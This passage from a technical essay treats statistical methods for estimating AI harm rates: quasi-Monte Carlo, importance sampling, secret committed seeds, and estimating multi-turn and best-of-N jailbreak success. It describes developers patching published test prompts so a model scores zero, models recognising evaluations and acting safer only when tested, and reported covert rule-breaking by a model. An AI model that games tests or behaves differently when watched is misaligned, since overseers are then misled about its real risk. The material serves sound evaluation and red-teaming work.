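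#### How the weights can undo the benefit

The integrand is now the verdict multiplied by the weight, which can be much harder to average than the verdict alone. Suppose the evaluator also raises ten other options from 10% to 50%, and these have no effect on harm. Each one multiplies the average squared weight by 0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 1.64, so all ten multiply it by about 140. The factor by which random prompts from Q reduce the variance, compared with random prompts from P, then falls from about 1,400 to 9. The weighted verdict also depends jointly on 13 coordinates, which is too many for 1,024 Sobol' points to balance.

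*On the error rate of importance sampling with randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2022) warns that simply replacing random points with evenly spread ones may not work well. One common choice of Q, a normal distribution fitted to the most important region, can reduce the variance of random sampling but make the integrand less suitable for quasi-Monte Carlo.

Mathematicians have proved that combining importance sampling with randomized quasi-Monte Carlo makes the error shrink quickly under certain conditions. Zheng, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence Conditions of Laplace Importance Sampling with Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo*, obtained an error close to 1/n for randomly shifted lattices, which extend the shifted grid to several dimensions. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for unbounded integrands with importance sampling* (2023) gives a rate close to n^(−3/2) for scrambled points. Du and He (2025),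 in *The L_p-error rate for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo self-normalized importance sampling*, cover the case where the evaluator knows P only up to a constant factor, and show that the rate depends on how fast the weighted integrand grows at extreme inputs. Their proof requires a smooth integrand, so it does not cover harm verdicts, which have jumps.

The general guarantees for scrambled points still apply if the weighted verdict has finite variance. An evaluator can ensure this by making Q a mixture in which P has a one-tenth share, which caps every weight at 10. With random points, the variance is then at most about ten times that of ordinary sampling, even if the rest of Q is poorly chosen.

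#### When to combine them

Combining importance sampling with quasi-Monte Carlo is worth trying when the evaluator can name a few options that probably cause the harm, when the sampling distribution Q makes the harm common enough to appear many times in the sample, and when harmful prompts have similar weights. If the weights vary widely, improving Q will probably help more than spreading the points evenly.

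Evaluators can also use arithmetic coding to spread a steered model's responses evenly. But this balances only the first few tokens, and the importance weights depend on every token, so it would do little to reduce the variation in weights that limits importance sampling on long responses.

The evaluator needs separate prompts for choosing Q and for estimating the harm rate, because using the same results for both introduces bias, as Sorokin and Rao note. Comparing scrambled replicates shows whether spreading the prompts evenly helps under Q, but not whether Q covers all the harm, since every replicate may miss the same rare, heavily weighted prompts.

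## Test points that are known before the model is fixed

The guarantees for random and scrambled prompts assume that the integrand f is fixed and the points are random. This holds if the developer finishes the model before the evaluator draws the prompts. If the developer can learn the prompts while still changing the model, f can depend on them, and the guarantees no longer apply.

Random sampling guarantees that, for any given function, most sets of points give a small error. An evaluator needs a stronger guarantee if the developer knows the points, because the chosen set must then give a small error for every function. No set of points can do this for harm verdicts, since the verdict could be 0 at every tested point and 1 everywhere else.

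### The Koksma–Hlawka inequality against an opponent

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality, |μ̂ − μ| ≤ D* × V(f), holds for every function and every set of points, whichever is chosen first. But Owen notes that the inequality is tight. For any given points and any ε > 0, an opponent can build a function whose error is greater than (D* − ε) × V(f).

Suppose a model is tested at the eight van der Corput points, 0, 1/8, …, 7/8, and fails exactly when x is above 7/8. Its harm rate is 12.5%, but it fails at none of the eight points, so the estimate is 0. The discrepancy is 1/8 and the variation is 1, so the bound is 1/8, which equals the error.

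L'Ecuyer (2017), in *Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo*, describes a way to turn the inequality into an equation by adding a third factor:

error = discrepancy × variation × confounding.

Confounding is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the function lines up with the points. If the harmful prompts fill one interval with a probability of 2%, the error bound for 1,024 van der Corput points is about 0.2 percentage points. The actual error is about 0.05 percentage points, so the confounding is about 1/4. In the eight-point example it is 1. A developer who knows the points can't change their discrepancy, but can increase both of the other factors.

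L'Ecuyer and Lemieux (1999) explain in *Variance Reduction via Lattice Rules* that such bounds are tight for the worst function and very loose for typical ones. Good results on typical functions do not protect against a developer who has a reason to produce an unusual one.

### Bakhvalov's bound

Requiring the function to be smooth helps little. In 1959, Nikolai Bakhvalov considered functions on the s-dimensional cube whose partial derivatives up to order r all stay below a fixed limit. He proved that for any n points, some function in this class has an error of at least a constant times n^(−r/s).

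We can see where this rate comes from by building a bump function, which is zero at every test point but has a large average. *Proof Techniques in Quasi-Monte Carlo Theory* (2014) describes this as a standard way to prove that no set of points can do better than a certain error. The construction has three steps:

1. Cut the cube into about 2n equal small cubes, whose sides have a length of order n^(−1/s). At least half of them contain no test point.
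2. Put a smooth bump in each empty cube that falls to zero at the edges. Because the derivatives are limited, a bump this narrow can only have a height of order n^(−r/s).
3. Average the function over the whole cube. The bumps occupy at least half the volume, so the average is also of order n^(−r/s), while the estimate from the test points is exactly zero.

With ten coordinates and a limit only on first derivatives, the rate is n^(−1/10), so halving the worst-case error takes 1,024 times as many prompts. The function needs five bounded derivatives for the rate to match the n^(−1/2) of random sampling. Giving the prompts unequal weights doesn't help, because Bakhvalov's result covers weighted averages too. A harm verdict has jumps and so has no bounded derivatives, which corresponds to r = 0, where the worst-case error doesn't shrink as prompts are added.

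An evaluator can get a better guarantee for fixed points by making stronger assumptions about the function. Owen describes classes of smooth functions for which a fixed set of points has a worst-case error close to 1/n in any number of dimensions. But one class that almost achieves this rate, scaled so that its largest variance is 1, excludes every function in which joint effects of three or more coordinates contribute a variance of 0.01. A change to the model's behavior on one particular prompt depends on all the coordinates at once, so the evaluator would be assuming that the developer hasn't made many such changes.

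### Moving second

Random sampling has a typical error of σ/√n in any number of dimensions, even for functions with jumps. Owen explains that this is consistent with Bakhvalov's theorem, in which an opponent chooses f after seeing the points, because random sampling draws the points after f is fixed.

He also recounts a version of this from L'Ecuyer's *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods with Applications in Finance* (2009), in which we pick the points and the devil picks the function. If we go first, the devil can use a bump function. If the devil goes first, our error can be smaller by a factor of order √n, or about 32 for 1,024 points. The devil can still pick the worst function for our method, but can't fit it to points we haven't drawn yet.

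### Patching the test prompts

Suppose an evaluator publishes a test of 1,024 prompts made from unscrambled Sobol' points, and a model has a true harm rate of 2%. For simplicity, suppose also that each prompt either always produces harm or never does. About 20 of the test prompts then produce harm. The developer corrects the model's behavior on those 20 prompts, each together with a neighborhood of very similar prompts that has a probability of one in a million. The model now scores zero on the test, but the corrections remove only 20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 from its true harm rate, which falls from 2% to 1.998%.

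An evaluator who treated the prompts as a random sample would report a 95% upper limit of 0.29%, about a seventh of the true rate. The chance of finding no harm in this model with a fresh random sample of 1,024 prompts would be about one in a billion.

A developer could produce this result without meaning to cheat. Fixing known failures is a normal part of safety training, and a developer may expect each fix to carry over to similar prompts. The published test can't show how far it does:

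| Probability of the neighborhood that each fix covers | True harm rate after 20 fixes | Harmful responses on the published test | Expected harmful responses on 1,024 fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.998% | 0 | 20.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 0 | 18.4 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.0% | 0 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.5 |

The last model really is much safer, but all four get the same score.

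#### Which assumption failed

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality still holds for the patched model. If harm originally filled one interval of a single coordinate, its variation was 2. Each patch makes a hole in the interval and adds 2 to the variation, so 20 patches raise it to 42, and the bound rises from 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The actual error of 1.998 points is well within the new bound, but about ten times the old one, which an evaluator would still get by using the original variation. If the variation was already infinite, as it usually is when several coordinates matter, it stays infinite after patching.

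The variance of a verdict hardly changes, falling from 0.01960 to 0.01958, so it can't be used to detect the patches. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024) gives a similar example, sin(kx), whose variance stays about the same as k increases while its variation grows in proportion to k.

The assumption that the model doesn't depend on the test points failed. A random sample fails in the same way once the developer has seen it. Unscrambled Sobol' points are also predictable, because anyone can generate them with standard software. If the developer knows the map from points to prompts, and the map involves no further random choices, the developer can work out the prompts even if the evaluator never publishes them.

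Increasing the number of points predictably doesn't fix the problem. Without randomization, a common check is to double n until the estimate settles. L'Ecuyer and Lemieux warn that for any fixed sequence of point sets, one can easily construct a function whose estimate settles on the wrong value. In the example, the first 4,096 Sobol' points include about 82 harmful prompts. Patching all of them would lower the harm rate by only 0.008 percentage points, but tests with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 prompts would all find no harmful prompts.

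### Drawing a secret seed after the model is fixed

The remedy is to randomize the points with a seed that the developer can't know until the model is final. Each randomized point x_i is uniformly distributed over the cube. If f doesn't depend on the seed, the expected value of f(x_i) is therefore μ for every i, and

E[μ̂] = (1/n) × (E[f(x₁)] + … + E[f(x_n)]) = (1/n) × nμ = μ.

This argument requires f to be fixed independently of the seed. If the developer knows the seed, f(x_i) can be zero for every i, whatever μ is. The argument holds even if f isn't smooth or the points aren't evenly spread. L'Ecuyer and Lemieux point out that a random shift makes the estimate unbiased for any set of points.

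With a new secret seed, the 20 patches in the example are almost useless to the developer. They cover 0.002% of the prompt distribution, so a scrambled set of 1,024 prompts hits an average of 0.02 of them. The expected estimate equals the true harm rate, 1.998%.

The seed also has to be hard to guess. Suppose the evaluator uses one of 100 likely values, such as the default in a popular program. The developer could generate all 100 tests and patch about 20 failures in each. These 2,000 patches would reduce the true harm rate only to 1.8%, but the measured rate would be zero with any of the 100 seeds. Owen mentions that some fast scrambling programs for computer graphics use fixed seeds, which makes sense for drawing images but gives no protection against this kind of patching.

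#### What an opponent can do without the seed

A developer who knows the design but not the seed can't bias the estimate, but can still make it less precise. For scrambled points, the gain coefficient Γ limits the damage, because the variance is at most Γ times that of random sampling for any function. The limit depends heavily on the design:

| Design | Largest variance, relative to random sampling | Largest standard error at a 2% harm rate (percentage points) |
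|---|---|---|
| 1,024 equal groups, one random prompt from each | 1 | 0.44 |
| Latin hypercube sampling, 1,024 prompts | 1.001 | 0.44 |
| Scrambled Faure points, 1,331 prompts, ten coordinates | 2.718 | 0.63 |
| Scrambled Sobol' points, 1,024 prompts, ten coordinates | 512 or 1,024 | 9.9 or 14 |
| Randomly shifted lattice, 1,024 prompts | 1,024 | 14 |

Latin hypercube sampling divides each coordinate into n equal intervals, puts one point in each, and matches the coordinates with one another at random. It balances each coordinate separately but not combinations of coordinates. L'Ecuyer and Lemieux report that its variance is at most n/(n − 1) times that of random sampling.

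A shifted lattice can do much worse than random sampling. Any function with finite variance is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its variance is the sum of the waves' squared sizes. Random sampling divides this whole sum by n, while a shifted lattice removes most waves completely but doesn't reduce the others at all. For an evenly spaced grid of n points on a line, the surviving waves are those that repeat a multiple of n times. If the function contains only those waves, the estimate's variance is n times that of random sampling.

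A developer could benefit from such a function even though the estimate is unbiased. In the earlier worst case for a shifted grid, where harm occurs at the same place in every step, a model with a 2% harm rate has a 98% chance of a perfect score. A random sample would almost certainly include some harm, so a developer who only needs to pass has much better odds with the grid. Even with ten independent shifts, the chance of a perfect score is 82%.

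Building this into a language model would be difficult, because the model receives the prompt but not its coordinates. In the five-factor template, every value of x₁ below 1/4 gives a fraud request, so the model can't respond to the later digits of x₁. Only the length coordinate carries finer detail into the prompt, and rounding to whole words removes much of it. A map that sorts a public pool of prompts along a single coordinate is easier to exploit, since a developer with the list could look up each prompt's position. An evaluator who expects serious attempts to exploit the test can use stratified or Latin hypercube samples, which prevent almost all of the possible loss of precision but may not reduce the error as much on ordinary models.

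### Reusing a seed

A seed usually stays secret only until the first test. If the developer hosts the model, the evaluator has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. After that, the seed is still safe to use on models that were already final, but not on later versions.

*Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* lists possible worst-case outcomes among the disadvantages of reusing the same fixed points across experiments. Programs that summarize large streams of data can have a similar problem. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a program that estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a random sign, +1 or −1, adds the results and squares the total. The estimate is correct on average for any list that doesn't depend on the signs. But if the list is the 1,000 signs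 themselves, the true sum of squares is 1,000 and the estimate is 1,000,000.

Woodruff and Zhou distinguish a white-box opponent, who sees the program's random choices, from a black-box opponent, who sees only its output. A developer who has the test prompts is like the white-box opponent. One who receives only a score has less information, but can still use it to fit the model to the test. Woodruff and Zhou emphasize that this kind of dependence can develop without malice, because people respond to earlier results.

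#### Learning from scores alone

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can happen in machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the roughly 500 sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The combined answers would score about 71% on the test, although the entrant has learned nothing that helps with new questions.

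A developer could do something similar with a harm test by making many small changes to a model and keeping those that lower its score. The effects of changes that lower the score only by luck add up if every test uses the same prompts, but if each test uses a new seed, such a change is no more likely than any other to help again.

New seeds don't prevent the simpler error of testing many versions and reporting the best result. If 20 versions all have a true harm rate of 2% and fail on unrelated prompts, the lowest of 20 estimates from 1,024 random prompts is typically about 1.2%. The evaluator can correct this by retesting the chosen version with another seed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on a popular public leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models. That leaderboard ranks models by users' preferences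 rather than safety, but the same selection effect applies.

#### Limiting what the scores reveal

One way to protect a test that has to be reused is to reveal less about it. Blum and Hardt's method publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) compare a result on the analyst's own data with the result on a reserved test set. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the result from their own data; otherwise, they get the test result with random noise added. Their method uses ideas from differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about any one item in a dataset.

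These methods suit tests with many thousands of items better than a small harm test. Ignoring constants, the proven error of Blum and Hardt's method after k submissions is

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For 100 submissions and 1,024 prompts, this is about 22 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the harm rate is 2%. The methods also assume that the developer doesn't see the test items, so they don't protect a test that runs on the developer's servers.

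For generated prompts, drawing a new seed is simpler and better than rationing the use of a fixed set. Rationing makes sense for a benchmark of expert-written questions, which is expensive to replace. But an evaluator with a template or a large private pool can easily produce another 1,024 prompts from the same distribution. The evaluator must still collect new responses, but testing a new version of the model requires that anyway.

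### Models that recognize tests

A secret seed hides which prompts the evaluator will use, but not what kind of prompts they are. If a template produces prompts unlike anything users write, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, even though those exact prompts are new to it.

Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2% when it takes a prompt to be real and 0% when it takes the prompt to be a test. If it recognizes 80% of test prompts and mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, the measured rate is 0.4% and the rate in real use is 1.8%, assuming its guesses are unrelated to which prompts are harmful. Using more prompts, spreading them more evenly or changing the seeds would still give an estimate of about 0.4%.

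Models could already recognize many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

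A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and their experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the measured improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

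Published tests can also get into training data by accident, and a model can then learn from them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an early version of the model that repeated details from the fictional scenario of an earlier safety study. Anthropic traced this to public transcripts from the study that had entered the training data. In that case, the leak made the model behave strangely rather than look safer.

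The best way to keep test prompts from being recognized is to make them hard to distinguish from real ones. Prompts sampled from recent user traffic, like those that Williams and colleagues used to forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, should be harder to recognize than filled-in templates. Evaluators also have to avoid clues outside the text. A developer could easily identify a thousand requests sent within an hour from a known evaluator's account, whatever the prompts contain.

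### Keeping tests comparable and reproducible

Fixed public prompts let anyone check what the evaluator asked, repeat the test and compare models on the same prompts. If every test uses different secret prompts, readers have to trust the evaluator, and part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the prompts.

The evaluator can keep most of these advantages by committing to a seed before the test and publishing it afterward. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible. It turns a seed into a short code, in such a way that nobody can feasibly work back from the code to a long random seed or find another seed with the same code. The procedure could be:

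1. The evaluator publishes the prompt distribution, the map, the number of prompts, the judge and the hash of a secret seed.
2. The developer finishes the model and publishes a hash of its weights.
3. The evaluator generates the prompts from the seed and runs the test.
4. The evaluator publishes the seed, the prompts and the verdicts. Anyone can check that the seed matches the earlier hash and produces the same prompts.
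5. The next model gets a new seed.

The seed should be long, for example 256 random bits. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a developer could quickly hash all of them to find the one that matches. If the map uses a language model to write the prompts, the evaluator should publish the texts themselves, because the model may not reproduce them exactly on different hardware.

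This procedure restricts the evaluator as well as the developer. Without a commitment, an evaluator could try many seeds and report the one with the most convenient result. The evaluator could still secretly give the seed to the developer before the model is final. To prevent this, the two parties could compute the final seed from the committed number and a public random number that nobody knows until after step 2, such as a lottery result.

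To compare two models, the evaluator can wait until both are final and then test them on the same new prompts. This keeps the main statistical benefit of a fixed test. For example, suppose two models are vulnerable to the same 4% of prompts, and each responds harmfully to those prompts half the time. With 1,024 random prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between their harm rates is 0.62 percentage points if the models get different prompts and 0.44 if they get the same ones.

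Comparing a new model with one that is no longer available is harder, because the evaluator can't run the old model on the new prompts. The evaluator has to compare estimates from different seeds and accept the larger error, though spreading the prompts evenly can reduce it. Reusing the old prompts would give a smaller standard error, but the result could be badly biased if the developer trained the new model on them.

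The old prompts can still help detect this kind of training. The evaluator can run the new model on an old published set and a new secret set from the same distribution. The patched model would produce no harmful responses on the old set and about 20 on the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. If the model produced 12 harmful responses on the old set and 20 on the new one, the difference would be 8, with a standard error of about 5.7 for random prompts.

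## Evaluators and attackers who adapt to results

A secret seed stops a developer from fitting the model to the test prompts. It doesn't solve the problems that arise when evaluators or attackers change the prompts in response to what the model does. People call several quite different situations of this kind adversarial:

| Situation | Quantity to estimate | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An attack program makes random choices by fixed rules | The program's success rate, which is an ordinary average | Even spacing may add little precision, because success can depend abruptly on many random numbers |
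| An evaluator favors prompts that worked before | The harm rate under P | The harmful fraction is a biased estimate |
| Real attackers follow another distribution, Q | The harm rate under Q | The estimate converges to the harm rate under P |
| Someone searches for the worst prompt, or retries until one works | A maximum over prompts or tries | Guarantees about averages don't limit it |

### Attack programs with random choices

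An attack program tries to make the model comply with a harmful request, often over several turns, choosing each message based on the model's replies. If the program's rules, the model and the judge are fixed, the outcome depends only on the random numbers they use. We can collect these numbers into a point x in the cube and let f(x) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program's success rate is the average of f over the cube. Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimates this rate without bias because each point is uniformly distributed.

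Every run has to start from scratch. If the program reuses successful messages from one run in the next, later runs have a different f, and the evaluator has to treat the whole series as a single run.

Even spacing adds more precision for some attacks than for others. Suppose a program has five turns, each turn depends on its own random number, and the program succeeds 2% of the time. If it succeeds when any one turn works, main effects (the effects of each number on its own) explain 99% of the variance, so even spacing can help a lot. If all five turns have to work, main effects explain only 12%. Programs that react to replies probably have many joint effects, because the same random number selects a different message after a different reply. A five-turn program that uses one random number for each message and one for each reply has ten coordinates. For long runs, the evaluator can use evenly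 spread coordinates for the first few choices and ordinary random numbers for the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

#### Certified rates for conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimated success rates of this kind. For each of 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, the researchers generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined several distributions over conversations. In the independent version, a program picks each question at random. In the connected version, each question is linked to the next. In the adaptive version, the program favors questions closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and questions further from it after a refusal.

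For each goal and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations and calculated a 95% interval for the probability that a conversation includes a catastrophic response. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives guaranteed coverage for a proportion estimated from independent draws. The median limits across goals included:

| Model and topic | Independent | Connected | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
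| DeepSeek-R1, chemical and biological | 55–82% | 22–50% | 21–49% |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybercrime | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, chemical and biological | 0.1–11% | 0.1–11% | 0.1–11% |

The independent questions worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and worst against gpt-oss-120b, so no single distribution gives the highest rate for every model. The comparison is confounded, however, because only the independent version added a jailbreak text, which it did for about a fifth of its questions.

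The sample size limits what these intervals can show about safer models, because the upper limit is 7% even if none of the 50 conversations includes a catastrophic response. Spreading the conversations evenly could make the estimates more precise, but the Clopper–Pearson interval would no longer apply. The evaluator would have to compare independent replicates to estimate the uncertainty.

*BEAVER* (2025) certifies the share of prompts that are risky by a chosen threshold. It calculates limits on the risk of each prompt without sampling responses, then uses 300 random prompts per task to estimate how common risky ones are. This share can differ greatly from the harm rate. Suppose two models each have a harm rate of 2%, and the threshold is 1%. If the first model fails half the time on 4% of prompts and never on the others, its risky share is 4%. If the second fails 2% of the time on every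 prompt, its risky share is 100%.

### Averaging over prompts chosen for their results

Suppose P consists of two equally common families of prompts with harm rates of 4% and 0%, so μ is 2%. An evaluator notices that only the first family elicits harm and takes 90% of the test prompts from it. The expected harmful fraction is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 0% = 3.6%.

Adding prompts in the same proportions only brings the estimate closer to 3.6%. Exploring this way is sensible for finding failures, but the raw success rate isn't an estimate of μ.

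#### Correcting with recorded probabilities

The evaluator can remove the bias by recording the probability q(x) of each choice and multiplying each verdict by P(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling. In the example, verdicts from the first family get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and verdicts from the second get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The expected weighted average is 0.9 × 4% × 0.56, or 2%.

The correction works even if the evaluator keeps changing the probabilities. Let qᵢ(x) be the probability of choosing x as the i-th prompt, given all the earlier results. The expected value of the weighted verdict is then

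Σ qᵢ(x) × [P(x)/qᵢ(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x) = μ,

whatever those earlier results were. The evaluator has to fix qᵢ before drawing the prompt, and must never give a probability of zero to a prompt that occurs under P and might elicit harm.

In the example, the corrected estimate from 1,024 prompts has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for random sampling, because the evaluator tested more prompts where the verdicts vary. But if the true rates are 3% and 1%, the standard error rises to 0.57 points, since every harmful response from the second family has a weight of 5. The evaluator can cap every weight at 2 by drawing from P with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise using earlier results to choose the prompt.

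A human red-teamer who follows a hunch usually can't say how likely they were to try a particular prompt, so their success rate can't be corrected by weighting. Averaging within each family and combining the averages in the proportions of P removes most of the bias, but not all of it. Suppose a family has a harm rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries one prompt from it, then a second only if the first elicits harm. The family's average is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is 37.5%, because the evaluator stops when the first prompt doesn't elicit harm and never collects further results that could raise the average.

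An evaluator can combine adaptation with even spacing by working in batches. For each batch, they choose a distribution based on the earlier results, map a newly scrambled set of points to it, and weight the verdicts. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate whatever the earlier results were, so the simple average over a fixed number of batches is also unbiased.

#### Stopping early and skipping prompts

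Choosing when to stop based on the results also causes bias. If an evaluator tests random prompts until one elicits harm and reports 1 divided by the number of prompts, the average report is 8% when μ is 2%, because short runs give very high estimates. If the evaluator instead stops at the r-th harmful response, with r at least 2, and this takes N independent prompts, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of μ.

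That correction doesn't apply to evenly spread prompts, because their verdicts aren't independent. Stopping partway through a set also leaves the net incomplete. It's better to finish each scrambled set and decide only between sets whether to continue. The betting intervals of Jain and colleagues remain valid under this rule, because their guarantee holds however long the test runs.

Skipping prompts that look unpromising has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator with 1,024 evenly spread prompts skips half of the second family because it seems harmless. About 20.5 of the remaining 768 prompts elicit harm, so the estimated harm rate is 2.7%. If the evaluator instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to skip each seemingly harmless prompt, they can remove the bias by doubling the weight of those they keep, but the prompts they keep are no longer evenly spread.

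### Attackers with a different distribution

The 3.6% in the example is the correct harm rate for a population of attackers who take 90% of their prompts from the first family. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the underlying population quantities (conceptual coherence) and the rates actually measure those quantities (measurement validity). Rates of 2% and 3.6% from different distributions don't show that one model is safer than another.

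Let μ_P and μ_Q be a model's harm rates under P and under the attackers' distribution Q. The error of an estimate of μ_P shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts, but the difference between μ_P and μ_Q stays the same. To limit that difference, we can use the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of prompts. The difference between the harm rates is

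μ_Q − μ_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] h(x).

Since h(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when h(x) is 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 everywhere else. In that case it equals TV(P, Q), and the same argument works in the other direction, so

|μ_Q − μ_P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

For example, suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of P but 10% of Q, and the two distributions otherwise have the same proportions. The distance is then 9.9 percentage points, so if μ_P is exactly 2%, the bound allows any μ_Q from 0% to 11.9%. The possible range is almost as wide, from about 1.8% if that kind of prompt never elicits harm to about 11.7% if it always does. Cutting the standard error of the first estimate from 0.44 to 0.05 points hardly changes this range.

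The bound is most useful when attackers are a small minority. If 1% of traffic comes from attackers and the other 99% follows P, the distance is at most 0.01, so the harm rate over all traffic is at most 3%. For the attackers alone, the distance may be close to 1, so the bound rules out almost no harm rates. Matching P and Q on the factors of a template doesn't guarantee a small distance, because attackers could use the same topics, languages and tones with completely different wording.

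#### Reweighting old results

An evaluator who knows Q can reuse results from P by multiplying each verdict by Q(x)/P(x). In the two-family example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the expected weighted average is 3.6%. With 1,024 random prompts from P, the weighted average has a standard error of 0.79 percentage points, compared with 0.58 for 1,024 new random prompts from Q.

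The weights become unreliable when prompts that are rare under P are much more common under Q. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of P and 10% of Q, its weight is about 100. A random sample of 1,024 has a 36% chance of containing no such prompts. If it does contain some, each harmful response to one adds about ten percentage points to the estimate. Weighting cannot account for prompts that have zero probability under P, such as a jailbreak that attackers invent after the test.

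The evaluator doesn't know Q. Logs of detected attacks omit the undetected ones, which may be the most successful. Q also changes with the model, because attackers abandon methods that stop working. Testing several plausible versions of Q separately, as Wang and colleagues did, is more informative than applying one uncertain set of weights.

### The worst prompt and repeated attempts

A determined attacker needs only one prompt for which h(x) is high. A low average μ limits how common such prompts are but does not rule them out. Prompts with a harm probability of at least c can make up at most μ/c of P, because otherwise they alone would raise the average above μ. Suppose an evaluator sees no harm on 1,024 random prompts and concludes that μ is at most 0.29%. Prompts that cause harm at least half the time then make up at most 0.58% of P. If P covers a billion equally likely prompts, there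 could still be 5.8 million of them.

The Koksma–Hlawka inequality and the variance guarantees for scrambled points don't change this, since they only limit the error of an average. Evenly spread points leave smaller gaps than random ones, which could help a search if harm changes gradually. But in many dimensions the gaps are large for any set of points. For example, 1,024 smaller cubes centered on the test points can cover a ten-dimensional unit cube only if their sides are at least 1/2. So some untested prompt differs from every tested one by at least a quarter of the full range in at least one coordinate.

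*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) certifies safety in the worst case, along the most dangerous path a conversation could take. If the model stays safe with a probability of at least 99% at each turn, even in the worst case, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only a 60.5% chance of staying safe over 50 turns. To get a tighter bound, the method divides conversations into modes, which are regions of the embedding space where they tend to stay. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each mode and during each move between modes, then takes the lowest result over all possible paths. The intervals of Wang and colleagues cover only the average conversation under each distribution, so an attacker who picks the most effective conversation could succeed more often.

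#### Predicting success after many tries

If an attacker makes N independent attempts at a request and each succeeds with probability θ, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this probability over a set of requests gives the attack success rate at N tries. Because the rate is an average over requests, evenly spread requests could help to estimate it, but testing every request 1,000 times takes many model calls.

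Trying each request 100 times and putting the observed success rate into the formula underestimates the chance of success for requests that never succeed in those tries. If θ is 1 in 500, there is an 82% chance of seeing no success, and the formula then predicts that the attack will never work, although the true chance of success within 1,000 tries is 86%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that makes better use of the same data. It assumes that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded is then proportional to N^(−α). SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each request and extends the observed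 rate at n tries to N tries:

rate at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n tries) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. With 100 tries per request, or 15,900 in total for each combination, its predictions for 1,000 tries had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Evaluators should therefore expect its predictions to understate the risk somewhat.

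The results also show that a test with one try per request can mislead. On the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model succeeded more often than a simple method that alters text at random, but the simple method overtook it by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries, according to one judge, the simple method had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

SABER's assumptions matter most for the requests that are hardest to break. A Beta distribution gives zero probability to θ = 0, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as N grows, even if the model would never comply with some requests. The method also assumes independent attempts. Attackers who learn from their failures violate this assumption, as would evenly spread attempts. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe the chosen set of requests, so the predictions may not hold for a different set.

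### Sampling a stream that an attacker controls

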